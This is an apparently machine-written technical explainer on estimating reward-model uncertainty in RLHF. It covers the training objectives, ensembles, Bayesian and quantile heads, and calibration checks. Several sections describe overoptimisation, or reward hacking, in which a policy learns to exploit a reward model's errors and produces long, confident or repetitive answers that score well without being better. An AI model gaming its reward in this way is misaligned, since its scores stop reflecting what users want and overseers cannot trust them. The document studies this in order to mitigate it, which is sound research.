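# Using reward-model uncertainty to select preference data and guide policy optimisation in RLHF

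## How RLHF uses a reward model and where its uncertainty enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. Because the reward model learns from a finite and partly contradictory set of comparisons, its scores are more reliable for some answers than for others. Researchers are increasingly trying to estimate and use that reliability.

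### From demonstrations to a reward model

Developers usually run RLHF in three stages after pretraining, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reviews from a statistician's point of view. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a range of prompts and the pretrained model learns to imitate them. This teaches the model basic instruction following and a suitable format. Good demonstrations are expensive, though, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct response to copy. Comparing two drafts is usually much easier than writing an ideal one.

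In the next stage, the fine-tuned model produces two responses to a prompt and an annotator marks the better one. This gives a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements, in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the longer answer. The label records only that choice, not how much the correct name, the caveat or the extra length contributed to it, so a reward model has to infer this from many other pairs.

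A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. After training on the preference pairs, it can score any response to any prompt, including responses unlike any that annotators have seen. In the last stage, policy optimisation, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. The language model in this stage is called the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model is the *reference policy*.

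To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

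loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The loss is 0.05 for a margin of 3, 0.69 for a margin of 0, and 3.05 for a margin of −3, where the reward model scores the rejected response above the preferred one. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself, and anyone comparing scores across prompts or reward models must first set a common zero.

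### The objective and the algorithms that pursue it

If the policy simply maximised the reward, it would drift toward whatever responses the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the reference policy. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference policy does. The coefficient β sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this KL penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution,

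π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

The exponential amplifies errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 0.5. With β = 0.5, the best policy under this objective makes that response 2.7 times too likely relative to a correctly scored one. With β = 0.1, the factor is 148. Loosening the KL penalty to get more out of a good reward model therefore also increases the effect of its errors.

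No one can compute the exact solution for a real language model, because it requires a sum over every possible response. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), moves towards it in small steps. The policy samples responses, and each gets an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than a learned value function predicted. PPO then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, but it clips the incentive to make large changes. With a clipping range of 0.2, raising a well-scored token's probability brings no further gain once it is 20% higher than before the update. Clipping limits how far each step moves from the most recent policy, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference policy. Clipping slows the exploitation of an overrated response but doesn't prevent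 it, because the response can earn a positive advantage again at the next step.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around and solved it for the reward, which gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

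DPO loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Training then resembles ordinary supervised learning on preference pairs, with no sampling from the policy. Each pair's weight in the update depends on how wrongly the policy's implicit reward ranks it. This weighting is sensible when the labels are correct, but if an annotator has marked the worse response as preferred, a policy that ranks the pair correctly appears badly wrong, and the bad label gets a large weight.

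Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It keeps PPO's clipping and a KL penalty but drops the value function. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt, and the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a σ of 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.06 give the same advantages, although gaps that small are probably well within the reward model's error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias toward prompts with little variation and a proposal to drop the division by σ. However, dropping it gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few responses succeed.

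### Two responses with the same score

Suppose a developer trains ten reward models on the same task and uses their average score as the reward. Response A gets ten scores between 1.9 and 2.1, with an average of 2. Response B gets a score of 3 from eight models and −2 from the other two, which also averages to 2. Response B follows an example in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), where two of ten reward models flag a suspect response that the other eight score highly.

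Policy optimisation treats A and B alike. With β = 1, the exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each by exp(2), or 7.4, before normalisation. If the two dissenting reward models are right about B, the factor for B should have been exp(−2), or 0.14, and the policy will produce B about 55 times too often relative to A. Averaging discards the fact that the scores for A spread by at most 0.1 while those for B have a standard deviation of 2.

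An ordinary reward model outputs a single score for each response, with no estimate of how uncertain that score is. The Bradley-Terry probability, computed from two responses' scores, predicts how often annotators would prefer one response to the other if the scores were right, so it does not measure confidence in the scores themselves. A predicted 50% may mean that the reward model had hardly any relevant training data, or that it had plenty and annotators are evenly split.

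Statisticians call these two situations *epistemic* and *aleatoric* uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant data, and more data could reduce it. A reward model trained mostly on English small talk has high epistemic uncertainty when it scores legal advice in Portuguese. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement in the labels, and more labels of the same kind would not remove it. For example, if careful annotators disagree about whether a two-line answer is better than a full explanation, the next five hundred annotators will divide in the same way.

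Part of what looks like noise in a pooled preference dataset may become predictable once a reward model takes the annotator's background into account. PRISM records the backgrounds of its 1,500 participants, who came from 75 countries, so that researchers can study how preferences vary. Liu and colleagues describe several personalised reward models of this type, and they point out that the harder decision, which comes first, is whether to target an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's.

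### Overoptimisation

RLHF trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, and the highest scores include the largest overestimates. Reward-model errors therefore matter more than they would if they fell at random on the policy's responses. The reward model can be accurate on held-out preference pairs while the policy learns to produce the responses on which it fails. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking, and in language models it often leads to long, confident or repetitive answers.

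Measuring the effect with people would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this with a synthetic design that later work has often copied. Working at OpenAI with GPT-3 models, they replaced the human labeller with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores, using PPO in some runs and best-of-n in others. Best-of-n means sampling n responses and keeping the one the proxy scores highest.

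The proxy score climbed. The gold score climbed with it for a while and then turned down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves described the gold score:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- PPO: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), so a smaller b lets the developer optimise further before quality drops. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions in a new experiment up to n = 60,000.

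They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to the policy moving to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has seen only cases where longer responses were better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent, well-behaved noise would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus such noise, with equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 would bring an expected gold gain of 1. Selecting on the proxy would waste some effort on the noise, but it would never lower the expected gold score. The problem is largely epistemic, and more comparisons did help, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many pairs improved results substantially, while training four times on the same pairs made no difference.

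In these experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score available at a given KL divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. A plausible explanation is that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is the same whether or not the reward model is reliable on the outputs the policy is moving towards.

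The gold reward model and the proxies share an architecture, and the design cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. It also cannot reveal a gap between what a label records and what the annotator wanted.

DPO has the same problem, even without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the PPO curve fitted DPO-type methods well, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Penalising length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

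*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the original design at a larger scale and also varies the amount of preference data. It uses a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper derives that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and doubling the comparisons adds about 0.7 nats (KL divergence measured with natural logarithms). When labels were free of noise, the square-root-of-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy.

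Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human labels. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 for each of 128 test prompts. Their theory also assumes that whoever picks the pairs has no prior knowledge of the rewards. Active data collection deliberately breaks that assumption, and they leave it to future work. The slow improvement from unselected comparisons still makes active collection attractive to try.

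### Where learned reward models still have a place

Much of today's reinforcement learning on language models uses no learned reward model. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer or run the tests, and GRPO works just as well with the checker's reward of 0 or 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program takes few resources to run, gives the same score every time and is harder to exploit than a learned scorer. It reserves learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness, which no program can verify. Liu and colleagues call verifiable rewards a complement to RLHF, because a correct final answer is a narrow measure of quality that leaves out safety, tone and style.

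For such open-ended tasks, developers also use a general language model as a judge, but its scores can also be unreliable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges under controlled conditions. With non-reasoning judges, it found the familiar pattern in which the policy's reward from the training judge kept rising while its reward from a separate gold-standard judge began to fall. Judges that reason before giving a verdict were much less prone to this and led to policies that scored very highly with the gold-standard judge. Because the study measured success by another judge's score rather than by human preference, it is stronger evidence that the judges agree with each other than that users are better served.

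### Where an uncertainty estimate can act

A developer can use an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to filter, reweight or order existing preference pairs. Pairs with doubtful labels can be removed, relabelled or given less weight in training, and the estimate can also determine the order in which the model trains on the pairs. These methods mostly address label noise, and they risk discarding hard but correctly labelled examples along with mislabelled ones.

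The uncertainty estimate can also help choose which comparisons to send to annotators, by identifying those whose labels would most improve the reward model. Whether these labels are worth paying for depends on the kind of uncertainty. Labels on a subject that is rare in the training data will improve the model, whereas more labels on a question that divides people will mostly confirm that they disagree.

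Finally, the uncertainty estimate can enter the policy objective. The simplest version lowers a response's reward in proportion to its uncertainty, which would separate response B from response A in the example of the ten reward models. Other versions leave the reward unchanged and reduce the response's effect on the policy update, or send the response to a stronger judge. All of them need an estimate that stays informative on the unusual responses that optimisation produces, where the reward model has the least data.

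## Getting an uncertainty estimate from a reward model

A developer usually has to change what they train to get an uncertainty estimate from a reward model. Most methods produce several plausible scores for the same response and measure their spread. Others calculate the spread from the training data, or train the reward model to output a distribution instead of a single score. All of these estimates are called uncertainty, but they don't all measure the same thing.

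### Full ensembles

The most direct method is to train the reward model several times. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons with the same settings. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. Every member of the ensemble then scores each response. With rᵢ for the score from member i and k for the number of members,

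mean(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

u(x, y) = √[ Σᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − mean(x, y))² / (k − 1) ].

When there are many relevant comparisons, they largely determine the score, so members trained with different seeds give similar scores. The scores differ more when comparisons are scarce, because the seed then has more influence. The spread u is therefore an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Papers differ in the exact formula. Coste and colleagues used the variance (the square of u) and divided by k rather than k − 1, which makes the variance 20% smaller with five members. Anyone reusing another paper's penalty coefficient should check both choices.

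Changing only the fine-tuning seed may not make the members of an ensemble different enough. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the pretraining seed. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. For summarisation, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses. Most developers can't afford several pretraining runs, so their ensembles usually vary only the fine-tuning seed and will tend to understate the uncertainty.

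A small ensemble also gives a noisy estimate of the variance in its scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the relative error of the variance estimate from k members is √(2/(k − 1)), which Hahami and colleagues put at 71% for five members. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members.

An ensemble of five reward models requires five training runs, five sets of weights and five forward passes per response. If each model has 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, the weights alone take up 80 GB. Coste and colleagues argue that this still takes less compute than pretraining a larger reward model. Their argument is weaker when a developer can download a larger pretrained model.

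### Giving the members a common zero

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so the members of an ensemble can differ by an arbitrary offset, which can distort the uncertainty estimate. Suppose one member scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 7 and 6. Both predict that annotators will prefer A 73% of the time, but the standard deviation of each response's scores is 3.5. A method that penalises uncertainty would penalise both responses because of an offset that the comparison data cannot determine.

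The offset can differ from prompt to prompt, so subtracting one overall average from each member doesn't remove it. Eisenstein and colleagues instead added a term to the training loss for each pair:

centring term = η × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with η a small positive number.

This pulls the two rewards towards equal and opposite values. In the example, both members would move towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the spurious spread would disappear. The correction also matters for rules that take the minimum or median across members, because their results would otherwise depend on the arbitrary offsets.

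*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimators, adopts the centring term and describes it as crucial and often overlooked. However, its own hyperparameter search for an ensemble of small heads set the term's coefficient to zero on three of the ten base models.

Centring makes scores less useful for comparisons across prompts, because two excellent responses to one prompt and two terrible responses to another both end up centred on zero. A developer can also remove the offset without retraining, either by subtracting each ensemble member's average score over several responses to the same prompt, such as the group that GRPO samples, or by measuring the spread of the margin between two responses, where the offset cancels. Reward models trained on absolute ratings don't have this free offset.

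### LoRA adapters and small heads

Ensembles need more memory and computation mostly because they copy the underlying language model. Lighter ensembles share one copy, called the backbone, and train only small parts separately. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an estimate that developers can add to an existing reward model, because of the memory and computation that ensembles need.

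Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 correction needs 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many. The ETH researchers trained eight such adapters, each with its own linear output layer, and computed the mean and spread of their outputs as for a full ensemble.

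This saves a lot of memory but much less computation. Each adapter changes the hidden states throughout the network, so each member still needs its own forward pass. The ETH group limited this method to models of up to 4 billion parameters, even on a machine with four NVIDIA GH200 GPUs.

Small heads save computation too. The frozen backbone processes the prompt and response once and produces an embedding z, a vector that summarises them. Twenty heads, each a small neural network with 128 units per layer, then turn z into 20 scores. With an embedding of length 4,096, each head has about half a million parameters.

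Heads this similar could easily learn the same function. To prevent this, the training loss penalises moving a head's weights away from their random starting values. Where the comparisons clearly favour certain scores, they outweigh this penalty. Elsewhere, each head keeps part of its arbitrary initial behaviour, so the heads disagree.

However, all the heads use the same embedding. If the backbone gives a subtly wrong answer nearly the same embedding as a correct one, the heads will score both alike and the estimated uncertainty will be low. The estimate therefore depends on what the backbone has learned. In the ETH comparison, small heads did much better on a backbone that had already been trained as a reward model.

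### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each step. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so one model can score the same response several times with different random masks. The spread of those scores is the uncertainty estimate u.

*RewardUQ* implements this on a policy trained with DPO. Each mask i gives a slightly different policy πᵢ, and so a different implicit reward β log(πᵢ/π₀).

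Dropout acts just before the layer that turns hidden states into token probabilities, so the backbone runs once and only the last layer reruns for each of 20 dropout masks. This method trains only one model, but scoring also requires the reference policy.

The weakness of dropout is that the spread depends on a rate the developer chooses, and a higher rate widens it even when the training data stay the same. The ETH search tried rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found dropout to be a poor approximation to the Bayesian posterior. In the DPO version, the spread will probably also tend to be larger for longer responses, even when their quality is no harder to judge, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

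### A Bayesian linear head

A developer can train one head instead of many and calculate how much its weights could change while still fitting the data. A linear head computes the reward as r(x, y) = θᵀz, where θ is a vector of weights. The more a small change to θ in some direction worsens the fit, the more precisely the comparisons determine θ in that direction. When the fit barely changes, many other values of θ are almost as plausible.

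The Laplace approximation turns this idea into a normal distribution over θ. Its centre is the trained weights, and its covariance is the inverse of H, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With a prior that favours small weights, of strength c,

H = Σ w × (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + c × I

u(x, y) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. Each pair's weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability. The weight falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.045 at a margin of 3, because pairs the model predicts confidently provide less information about the exact value of θ.

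For example, if an embedding has two features and the training pairs varied a lot in the first but little in the second, H might have 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with z = (1, 0) would then have an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with z = (0, 1) would have 0.5, because its score depends on the second feature, about which the training pairs contained less information.

Scoring a response takes one forward pass and a multiplication by a d × d matrix, where d is the length of the embedding. When d is 4,096, the matrix has about 17 million entries, which is small compared with a backbone of billions of parameters.

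The exact Hessian is awkward to maintain as new comparisons arrive, because w depends on θ and every update to θ changes all the weights. The ETH implementation follows earlier work and drops w, so each new pair only adds one term to H. Since w never exceeds 0.25, this shortcut at least halves u wherever the data outweigh the prior. *RewardUQ* also sets its confidence intervals at 0.5u either side of the mean for the Bayesian head, but 2u for small heads and dropout. Raw values of u from different estimators are therefore not on a common scale.

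Without w, H depends only on which embeddings annotators have compared, not on their labels, so contradictory labels leave the estimate unchanged. The estimate measures coverage, which makes it about as purely epistemic as an estimate can be. But it relies on the embedding and the linear form being right, and it would not reveal an error in either.

A version of the offset problem also arises here. H is built only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so any feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. The uncertainty along that feature stays at the level set by the prior, however many comparisons the developer collects. The developer can avoid this by calculating the uncertainty of the margin between two responses to the same prompt, √((z − z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − z′)), where z and z′ are the responses' embeddings.

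Zhou and Biyik estimate uncertainty in weights beyond the last layer. They assume that the useful variation in a network's weights lies in a few directions, which they find from the path the weights take in an initial training run. After each comparison, they update a normal distribution over those directions with an extended Kalman filter, a method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. They can then draw any number of reward models from the distribution without training each one, and their method ran faster than ensembles. So far they have tested it on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

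### Heads that output a mean and a variance

A reward model can also be trained to predict how much people's ratings vary. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter reward model a head that outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ for each attribute. They trained it on HelpSteer 2, which has absolute ratings of each response for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Pairwise labels would be a weak basis for learning σ, because a 60% preference could come from a small difference in quality or from a larger difference with noisier ratings.

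The loss for a rating R is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. Leaving out a constant, it is

loss = (R − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ.

If a rating is 1 point away from μ, the loss is 1.31 with σ = 0.5, 0.50 with σ = 1, and 0.82 with σ = 2. The loss is higher when σ is too small or too large, and lowest on average when σ matches the head's typical error on similar responses. The head needs only one forward pass at inference.

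Lou and colleagues also tried training on a random sample from the predicted distribution and minimising its squared distance from the rating. On average this loss equals (R − μ)² + σ², which penalises any spread, so training pushed σ down to around 0.01. Yet this version ranked responses better on RewardBench, a standard test with 2,985 preference pairs. When both versions started from the stronger of two base models, it scored 92.9 and the likelihood version scored 91.7. A developer choosing by benchmark accuracy would therefore have picked the head whose variance was nearly useless. They used the likelihood version for their uncertainty experiments.

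They call σ² aleatoric uncertainty and sum it over the attributes. In practice, σ reflects whatever the mean fails to predict, which includes disagreement between annotators but also patterns that the reward model has not learned. The loss does not explicitly train σ to grow on unfamiliar responses. To test whether it does, they used multiplications with random numbers, such as 233 × 6124, and found much larger variances than on HelpSteer 2 examples. This evidence is thin because their appendix lists only three multiplications and three conversations, and the conversations come from the training data. A multiplication also has one right answer, so a large σ there can hardly reflect real disagreement about quality.

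A second test, on 2,000 held-out prompts, is more informative. Accuracy improved as Lou and colleagues discarded responses with high uncertainty. To capture epistemic uncertainty as well, they trained three of these reward models and took the largest gap between any two scores for the same response. That gap tends to grow with the number of models, so a threshold set for three will be too strict for ten.

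The estimates were also useful in training, at least by GPT-4's judgement. In repeated rounds of DPO, using every pair labelled by the reward model made the policy worse. Keeping only the least uncertain half made it better than a policy trained with a reward model designed for the same starting policy. With PPO, penalising responses above an uncertainty threshold raised the win rate against the starting policy from 60.2%, and the loosest of three thresholds worked best. These gains don't depend on whether σ² is aleatoric. But the reported DPO comparison is with all of the pairs rather than a random half, so some of the benefit could come from training on fewer bad labels per round or from training less.

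### Quantile heads

A normal distribution is a poor description of ratings that split into two camps. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, therefore estimated quantiles. The 5% quantile is the score that 5% of ratings fall below, the 50% quantile is the median, and so on. A layer learns the quantile at level τ from the loss

loss = τ × (R − q) if the rating R is at or above the prediction q, and (1 − τ) × (q − R) if it is below.

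At τ = 0.05, the loss for predicting one point too high is 19 times the loss for predicting one point too low. The best prediction is therefore the value that only one rating in 20 falls below.

Dorka trained a separate linear layer for each of 19 quantile levels, from 5% to 95%, on each of 19 attributes, for a total of 361 layers. Training them took little compute because he kept the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 backbone frozen, so he could compute the embeddings once and reuse them. A second network takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each attribute. The final quantile at each level is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at that level.

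This last step can hide the disagreement that the method is supposed to preserve. Suppose a response is certain to rate 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and both attributes have equal weight. Every quantile of the combined reward is then 0.5, so the distribution has no spread. A true mixture distribution, which is how Dorka describes the result, would have peaks at 0.1 and 0.9. The final distribution can still have two peaks if the ratings within an attribute do.

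Dorka presents the method as a model of aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of its quantiles does not widen just because relevant training data are scarce. The method scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for a similar reward model with single scores per attribute. He then trained one policy on the expected reward and another on a utility that gives more weight to low outcomes. The second policy had a similar mean but higher values in the bottom quarter of the distribution. But the same reward model was used for both training and measurement, so the result doesn't show whether people would have seen fewer bad responses.

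### The margin and the uncertainty about it

Some researchers simply treat a small reward margin between two responses as a sign of uncertainty. This requires only an ordinary reward model, which already scores both responses. But a margin near zero only means that the predicted preference is near 50%, which could be because the model lacks data or because annotators disagree. A large margin can also be wrong, especially on the unusual responses that optimisation favours.

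The margin doesn't show how much it could change if the developer retrained the reward model. An ensemble can estimate this by computing each member's margin and taking the standard deviation. Combining the separate uncertainties of the two responses gives a different result, because a member often errs in the same direction on both. The variance of the margin is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice the covariance between the scores. In the earlier example, where one member gave scores of 2 and 1 and the other gave 7 and 6, each response's score has a standard deviation of 3.5, but the margin has a standard deviation of 0.

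*RewardUQ* forms a cautious interval for the margin between two responses' scores, ignoring the covariance of their errors. The upper bound is the first response's highest plausible score minus the second's lowest, and the lower bound is the first's lowest minus the second's highest. For example, if the mean margin is 1 and each score can plausibly vary by twice its uncertainty of 0.5, the margin ranges from −1 to 3 and the preference probability from 27% to 95%. This interval can be much too wide when the errors are positively correlated. Conformal intervals instead take their width from errors on held-out examples.

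### Splitting the total into two parts

An ensemble of Bradley-Terry reward models can separate doubt about the label from doubt about the model. The calculation uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a preference probability p, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats at 50%. Then

total = entropy of the members' average probability

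aleatoric = average of the members' individual entropies

epistemic = total − aleatoric.

The epistemic part is also called the information gain. It is the amount that the label is expected to reveal about which member is right, and Zhou and Biyik use it to choose new comparisons. Here are three pairs, each scored by five members:

| Margins from the five members | Average probability | Total (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
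|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| +3, +3, −3, −3, 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| +4, +6, +8, +10, +12 | 99.6% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

On the pair where every margin is 0, all five members predict 50%. Total uncertainty is at its maximum, but a new label would not favour any member over the others. On the pair where the margins are +3, +3, −3, −3 and 0, the members predict 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% and 50%. The average of these probabilities and the margin-based prediction are both still 50%. But two members now confidently contradict two others, so a label would be strong evidence against two of these four.

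The spread of the rewards and the epistemic entropy can rank pairs differently. The pair with margins from +4 to +12 has a standard deviation of 3.2, slightly more than the 3.0 of the pair on which the members disagree about the winner. Yet its epistemic entropy is almost zero, because all five members agree on the winner. Entropy is more relevant for choosing which pairs to label. Policy optimisation depends on the size of the reward as well as the ranking, so the difference between 4 and 12 could have a large effect on the policy.

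The same calculation works for dropout or a Bayesian head, with random draws in place of ensemble members. Balanced Entropy is another score built from the distribution of predicted probabilities. All of these depend on the members having learned different things. If no member was trained on relevant data and all predict a margin near 0, the formula counts the uncertainty as aleatoric. A developer who trusts the split would then not collect the labels that the reward model needs.

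The table below compares the estimators, with k for the number of members and costs relative to an ordinary reward model.

| Estimator | Kind of uncertainty | Training cost | Cost of scoring a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Epistemic; entropy also gives an aleatoric part | k full training runs | k forward passes and k sets of weights |
| LoRA ensemble | As for a full ensemble | k small adapters on a shared backbone | k forward passes, but one set of backbone weights |
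| Ensemble of small heads | Epistemic, for a fixed embedding | k small networks | One forward pass plus k small heads |
| Monte Carlo dropout on a DPO policy | Nominally epistemic; depends on the dropout rate | One DPO run | One pass each through the policy and reference policy, with the policy's last layer repeated for each mask |
| Bayesian linear head | Epistemic, for a fixed embedding | One linear head and one matrix | One forward pass and one matrix multiplication |
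| Mean-and-variance head | Mainly aleatoric, mixed with model error | One run on absolute ratings | One forward pass |
| Ensemble of mean-and-variance heads, as in Lou and colleagues | Both | Three runs on absolute ratings | Three forward passes |
| Quantile heads | Aleatoric | Many linear layers on stored embeddings, plus a weighting network | One forward pass plus the small layers |
| Reward margin alone | Neither separately; only how close the predicted preference is | None | No extra cost once both responses have scores |

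## Testing the estimate before relying on it

An estimator returns a value of u for every response, even if u is unrelated to the reward model's errors. A developer can check whether u is related to those errors by using preference pairs held out from the reward model's training. The tests range from accuracy, which ignores u, to a count of the predictions that are both confident and wrong.

### Accuracy and calibration of the probabilities

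The first thing to check is the reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it gives the annotator's choice the higher score. An uncertainty estimate can't make up for a reward model that is barely better than chance. Where annotators often disagree, as they do about summaries, 70% may be close to the best achievable accuracy.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated reward model predicts an 80% preference, annotators make the predicted choice 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the predictions into bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps:

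ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

Here is the calculation for an invented set of 100 pairs. Each prediction is the probability that the response the reward model scores higher is the preferred one, so it is at least 50%.

| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Annotators agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 30 | 55% | 18 (60%) | 5 points |
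| 60–70% | 20 | 65% | 13 (65%) | 0 points |
| 70–80% | 20 | 75% | 14 (70%) | 5 points |
| 80–90% | 10 | 85% | 8 (80%) | 5 points |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 17 (85%) | 10 points |

The weighted average of the gaps is 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.05. The average prediction of 72% is only 2 points above the overall accuracy of 70% because underconfidence in the lowest bin partly cancels overconfidence in the higher ones.

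Policy optimisation favours high scores, so overconfidence matters most at the top of the range. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model for software-engineering agents, shows that when the score is a probability of success, the gap between the score and the true success rate multiplies the policy gradient. If solutions that score 0.95 work only 85% of the time, each update pushes the policy towards them too strongly.

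A developer can often reduce the ECE without retraining. Platt scaling replaces sigmoid(margin) with sigmoid(a × margin + b) and fits a and b to labelled pairs. A value of a below 1 makes overconfident predictions less extreme. If a is positive and b is zero, the ranking of responses doesn't change. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a and b on half of a benchmark subset and reported an ECE of 0.028 on the other half. Such a result holds only for the kind of pairs used in the fit.

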